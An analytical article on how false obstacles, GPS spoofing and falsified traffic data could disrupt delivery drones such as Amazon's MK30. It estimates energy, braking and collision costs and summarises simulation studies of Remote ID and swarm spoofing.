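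Losing the radio link or the GPS position can trigger the same responses. Sharifi and colleagues write that most commercial drones have rigid fail-safes, such as hovering or returning home, instead of switching smoothly to another form of navigation. Returning home may fail without GPS, and hovering keeps the drone within the attacker's reach. This criticism applies mainly to simpler aircraft, and the MK30's rules for choosing between these responses are not public.

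### What a false obstacle costs

Suppose a false obstacle appears on the map halfway along the route, and the planner knows about it from the start. If the drone flies straight to a point a distance *s* to the side of the obstacle and then straight to the customer, a route of length *D* grows by

$$2\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{D}{2}\right)^2+s^2}-D$$

Passing 500 metres to the side adds about 41 metres, or 0.3% of the route, while passing 2 km to the side adds about 650 metres, or 5%.

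A late detour adds more distance. If the false obstacle appears only 300 metres ahead, and the drone passes 500 metres to the side of it and rejoins the route 300 metres beyond it, the flight grows by about 570 metres. That is nearly 14 times the increase with early warning, but it still adds only 17 seconds.

Stopping is more expensive. Amazon has not published the MK30's energy reserve or its power use, so assume that the reserve would last for three minutes of cruising and that hovering takes three times as much power:

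| Response to the false obstacle | Extra time | Share of the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 500 m to the side, known from the start | 1.3 s | 0.7% |
| Pass 500 m to the side, detected 300 m ahead | 17 s | 10% |
| Pass 2 km to the side, known from the start | 20 s | 11% |
| Hover for 30 seconds | 30 s | 50% |
| Climb away from the yard and descend again | 57 s | 95% |

The last row uses the times in Amazon's flight profile and treats vertical flight as hovering. On these assumptions, a drone's reserve would cover one extra delivery attempt but not two. An attacker who creates a false obstacle in the yard can therefore use up the reserve much faster than one who blocks the route.

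A well-designed drone would turn back before this point and take the parcel home, so Amazon would lose a delivery but keep the aircraft. The danger is greater on the return flight, when the drone no longer needs the energy it set aside for the delivery but still has to reach the depot. If false obstacles then force it to hover for more than a minute, it may have to make a contingency landing using the same cameras that produced the false detections.

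### What happens when the drone detects a real obstacle too late

At cruising speed, the drone covers 100 metres in about three seconds. Its stopping distance depends on its speed *v*, its reaction time *t* and its deceleration *a*:

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the software reacts in half a second and the drone then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it travels 16 metres before braking and 106 metres while braking, or about 123 metres in total. This is probably optimistic for the MK30. Its normal flight profile allows 30 seconds to brake and descend from cruise, so it slows by an average of about 1 metre per second every second. At that rate, it would need almost 550 metres to stop.

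Swerving takes less room if the obstacle is narrow. With a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone moves 10 metres to the side in two seconds. Including the reaction time, it has to detect the obstacle about 82 metres ahead. A 10-metre swerve would be enough to get round a crane's mast, but not a wide building.

The energy of a collision is half the mass multiplied by the square of the speed. For an aircraft of 80 lb (36 kg), it comes to about 19 kilojoules at full cruising speed, as much as a fall from 54 metres without air resistance. Late detection still helps, because the drone hits the obstacle more slowly:

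| Distance at which the drone detects the obstacle | Speed at impact | Energy at impact |
|---|---|---|
| It never does | 32.6 m/s | 19 kJ |
| 60 m | 25 m/s | 11 kJ |
| 100 m | 15 m/s | 4 kJ |
| 123 m | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume the faster braking. A delay of less than two seconds, or about 19 frames if the software processes ten a second, can turn a safe stop into an impact at 25 metres per second. An attack therefore does not have to hide an obstacle for the whole approach.

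Flight experiments also suggest that delay matters a great deal. In *Joint Vision-Based Navigation, Control and Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs in Dynamic Environments* (2019), moving obstacles appeared in a drone's path at random speeds and after random delays, and the delay was more critical than the speed. *RAPTOR* (2020) tested a drone that had to turn a corner that hid an obstacle. With a planner that assumed unseen space was free, the drone reacted too late and crashed. A more cautious planner took a slightly longer path that let the camera see round the corner earlier, and the drone avoided the obstacle. Such a planner would also help a delivery drone when a building hides a crane, but not if the detector fails to recognise the crane once it is in view.

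Braking is much less of a problem over a customer's yard. The MK30 climbs at an average of about 1.9 metres per second after a delivery, so with the same reaction time and deceleration it could stop in about 1.3 metres. If a cable is 2 metres above the drone, the drone has enough room to stop as long as the software detects the cable within the first 0.4 seconds of the climb. Most of the danger in a slow collision comes from the fall afterwards. Hitting the cable would involve only about 65 joules, but the cable can stop a propeller, and if the drone then falls 6 metres, it hits the ground with about 2 kilojoules.

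### Where a false position takes the drone

Suppose that obstacle detection works, but a counterfeit GPS signal makes the drone's reported position drift sideways by 1 metre per second. The drone corrects by moving the other way. Its real course differs from the planned one by less than two degrees, but after 370 seconds it is about 370 metres from the customer, or about 15 houses away if each plot is 25 metres wide.

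The drone could then drop the parcel in the wrong yard. A check for people, animals and objects would not prevent this, because a stranger's yard can be just as clear. To detect the error, the drone would have to compare the yard with an earlier image of the right one, or look for something that identifies the address. The parcel would probably go to a neighbour rather than the attacker, unless the attacker had planned where the drift would end.

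The drone also loses the protection of its predefined route. If Amazon had checked a strip 50 metres to either side of the route, the drone would leave that strip after 50 seconds and fly the remaining 10.4 km over ground that nobody had checked for this flight. Its cameras could still detect obstacles there, but it would have no second safeguard if they failed.

How far out of place an obstacle is depends on when it was recorded. A tower that the drone's camera recorded three seconds ago is only 3 metres out of place relative to the drone. A tower from a map that Amazon loaded before take-off is wrong by the full drift, up to 370 metres. *Teach-Repeat-Replan* describes a related failure without an attacker, in which errors in a drone's position estimate build up and it hits an obstacle while its planned path looks clear. A planner should therefore give more weight to recent camera data than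 to the stored map when the two disagree, but the stored map is the better source for a cable that the camera cannot detect.

A false position also changes who is under the drone if it crashes. Ground-risk estimates commonly multiply the number of people per square metre by the area the falling aircraft would hit and by the share of people who are outdoors. In a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, 10% of them outdoors, a crash that affects 20 square metres would hit 0.004 people on average, or one person in every 250 crashes. Over a sports ground with one spectator per 10 square metres, the same crash would hit two people on average. Avoiding crowds therefore reduces the risk considerably, but a drift of 370 metres could cancel this benefit. These figures do not include the chance of a crash, and the density and area are assumptions.

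If the error remains on the way back, the drone will also miss the depot. The FAA puts the nearest homes at Tolleson about 1,300 ft (400 metres) west of the site, so a 370-metre error in that direction would bring the drone down just short of them. The attacker would have to keep sending the drone the false signal for the whole trip, which is much harder than disturbing it for a few seconds.

### How one false position affects other drones

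Spoofing a single drone can be more dangerous to the traffic around it than spoofing every drone in the area. If two drones were flying side by side on parallel routes 100 metres apart, and a false signal made one drift towards the other at 1 metre per second, they would meet after 100 seconds. If the signal caused the same drift in both, they would stay 100 metres apart.

Many small drones have no sensors that can reliably detect nearby aircraft, so a planner may depend on the positions those aircraft report. In the United States, drones broadcast their positions through Remote ID, which uses unencrypted radio messages that do not prove who sent them. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026) simulates how false positions affect parcel delivery. Between 4 and 16 drones flew from three depots across an area of one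 square kilometre. Another aircraft crossed the area in a straight line, did not avoid the drones and broadcast a position that was always wrong by the same amount.

Each delivery drone replanned every half-second. Its software gave points for reaching the destination and subtracted points for coming too close to other aircraft. One version trusted all the broadcasts, while the other received an alert that the intruder's broadcast position was false and avoided the area where the intruder probably was.

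The system estimated this area from the strength of the intruder's radio signal. In open air, a signal loses three-quarters of its power when the distance doubles. If an aircraft reports a position 100 metres away but its signal is only a quarter as strong as expected, it may be 200 metres away, or its transmitter may be weaker than assumed. The system therefore needs at least four receivers to solve for both the transmitter's power and its position in three dimensions.

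Webb and colleagues ran each scenario 30 times and counted the occasions when two aircraft came within 50 metres of each other:

| Delivery drones | With the intruder, broadcasts trusted | With the intruder, false position known | All encounters, broadcasts trusted | All encounters, false position known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1.93 | 1.73 |
| 12 | 1.40 | 0.37 | 4.93 | 4.07 |
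| 16 | 2.20 | 0.23 | 8.97 | 7.00 |

With 16 drones, knowing that the broadcast was false reduced close encounters with the intruder by almost 90%. But when the drones trusted the broadcast, three-quarters of all encounters were between ordinary delivery drones with correct positions, and the number of these encounters did not change. The simulated traffic was already unsafe without an attack, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to a real delivery service. Webb and colleagues write that their method lowered the total number of encounters in every scenario, but with four drones the total was slightly higher.

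The researchers triggered the alert automatically five seconds into each run, so the results measure the benefit of a warning, not how reliably the system would produce one. Even with 16 drones, the position estimates were typically off by 64 metres, more than the 50 metres that counted as a close encounter. The simulation left out signal reflections from buildings, which would make the estimates worse in a real city.

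The simulated drones flew at no more than 8 metres per second. Webb and colleagues chose a distance of 50 metres because it gives two drones flying towards each other about three seconds before they meet. Two MK30s at top speed would need almost 200 metres for the same warning. The MK30 also has an optical system for detecting other aircraft, which the simulated drones lacked, so it should depend less on accurate broadcasts.

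The effect can be stronger if drones fly in formation. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated groups of 5 to 15 drones that shared their positions and adjusted to one another. The attack shifted one drone's GPS position by 5 or 10 metres. Many defences ignore errors of this size because ordinary GPS can be wrong by as much. Another drone then moved to keep its place in the formation and hit an obstacle or a third drone, while the spoofed drone did not crash.

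Search software looked for a drone and a duration that would cause such a collision. With one control method, it found a working attack in 60.2% of missions on average, ranging from 28% to 94% depending on the size of the group and of the false shift in position. With another, the average was 86.5%. An attacker who picked a drone at random would succeed much less often. Some drones also stopped in front of an obstacle and made no further progress. Yao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the route, the obstacle's position and the control method, and they did not simulate wind.

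Delivery drones normally fly alone, so they are not subject to the pull towards a neighbour that caused many of these collisions. They still have to avoid each other, and a false position near a depot could push one drone into another's path, particularly if both react to the same report.

### Shared routes and traffic services

Operators can prevent many conflicts before take-off by sharing their planned routes with a traffic-management service. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025), which presents a simulator from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calls this strategic deconfliction and lists targeted cyberattacks among the cases that such simulators should cover. This planning does not protect against a false position during the flight. If the drone reports that it is on its assigned route when it is 370 metres away from it, the service has no reason to warn other traffic.

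An attacker could also falsify the service's data without tampering with any drone. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of communication security, describes false reports of aircraft in the path of real ones, false exclusion zones, and the removal of real zones. These correspond to false and missed obstacles, but could affect every drone that uses the service. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists similar threats to larger electric aircraft, including corrupted obstacle databases and failures that spread from one cloud service to others. Neither survey reports results from attacks on a working service.

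The effect on a fleet depends strongly on where the false obstacle is. The FAA assessed up to 469 deliveries a day from Tolleson over as many as ten hours, or one departure every 77 seconds. A false exclusion zone over the depot would block every route. If the routes spread evenly in all directions, a zone 2 km wide and halfway to the edge of the service area would block about 5% of them, and most of those flights could go round it.

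Closing the depot for ten minutes would safely delay about eight departures, but it would put returning drones at risk. If they arrive every 77 seconds and can circle for three minutes, as in the earlier energy example, those that arrive in the first seven minutes would run out of reserve before the depot reopens. Five or six would have to make contingency landings, unless Amazon has another landing site or a way to override the false closure. The exact number depends on the assumed reserve, but a service needs a safe alternative for drones in the air before it lets a depot close automatically.

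Research on crewed aviation suggests that false aircraft and false positions are more likely to cause disruption than collisions. *Cyber Threat Impact Analysis to Air Traffic Flows Through Dynamic Queue Networks* (2018) modelled false aircraft that made controllers close a route, and altered positions that sent more traffic onto other routes. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) simulated false aircraft near six airports in the United States and Europe and estimated a 40% to 50% chance of a successful attack. It reported that mid-air collisions were unlikely but that the disruption would probably affect many nearby aircraft. These findings may understate the collision risk for drones, because crewed aircraft fly much farther apart than drones near a depot and have pilots and controllers who can question a false report.

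A printed sign or projected light that misleads one MK30 may also mislead the next one that passes it, since both probably run the same network. The route-closing rule that would have kept the second drone in Tolleson on the ground would limit the damage here too, especially if it also covered unexplained detours. A software fault that does not depend on location is harder to contain, because closing one route would not protect drones on other routes.

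Sharifi and colleagues recommend that operators compare data from several providers, check when each message was sent, and fall back on cautious flight or a return to base if they cannot verify the data. These measures make a dangerous deception harder, but they also make it easier to stop deliveries, because an attacker would only have to make the data look unreliable. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the pending federal rule will cover safe separation distances, security and information-sharing. A separation distance based only on normal GPS error would not leave room for a drone that drifts a metre every second while reporting that it is on course.
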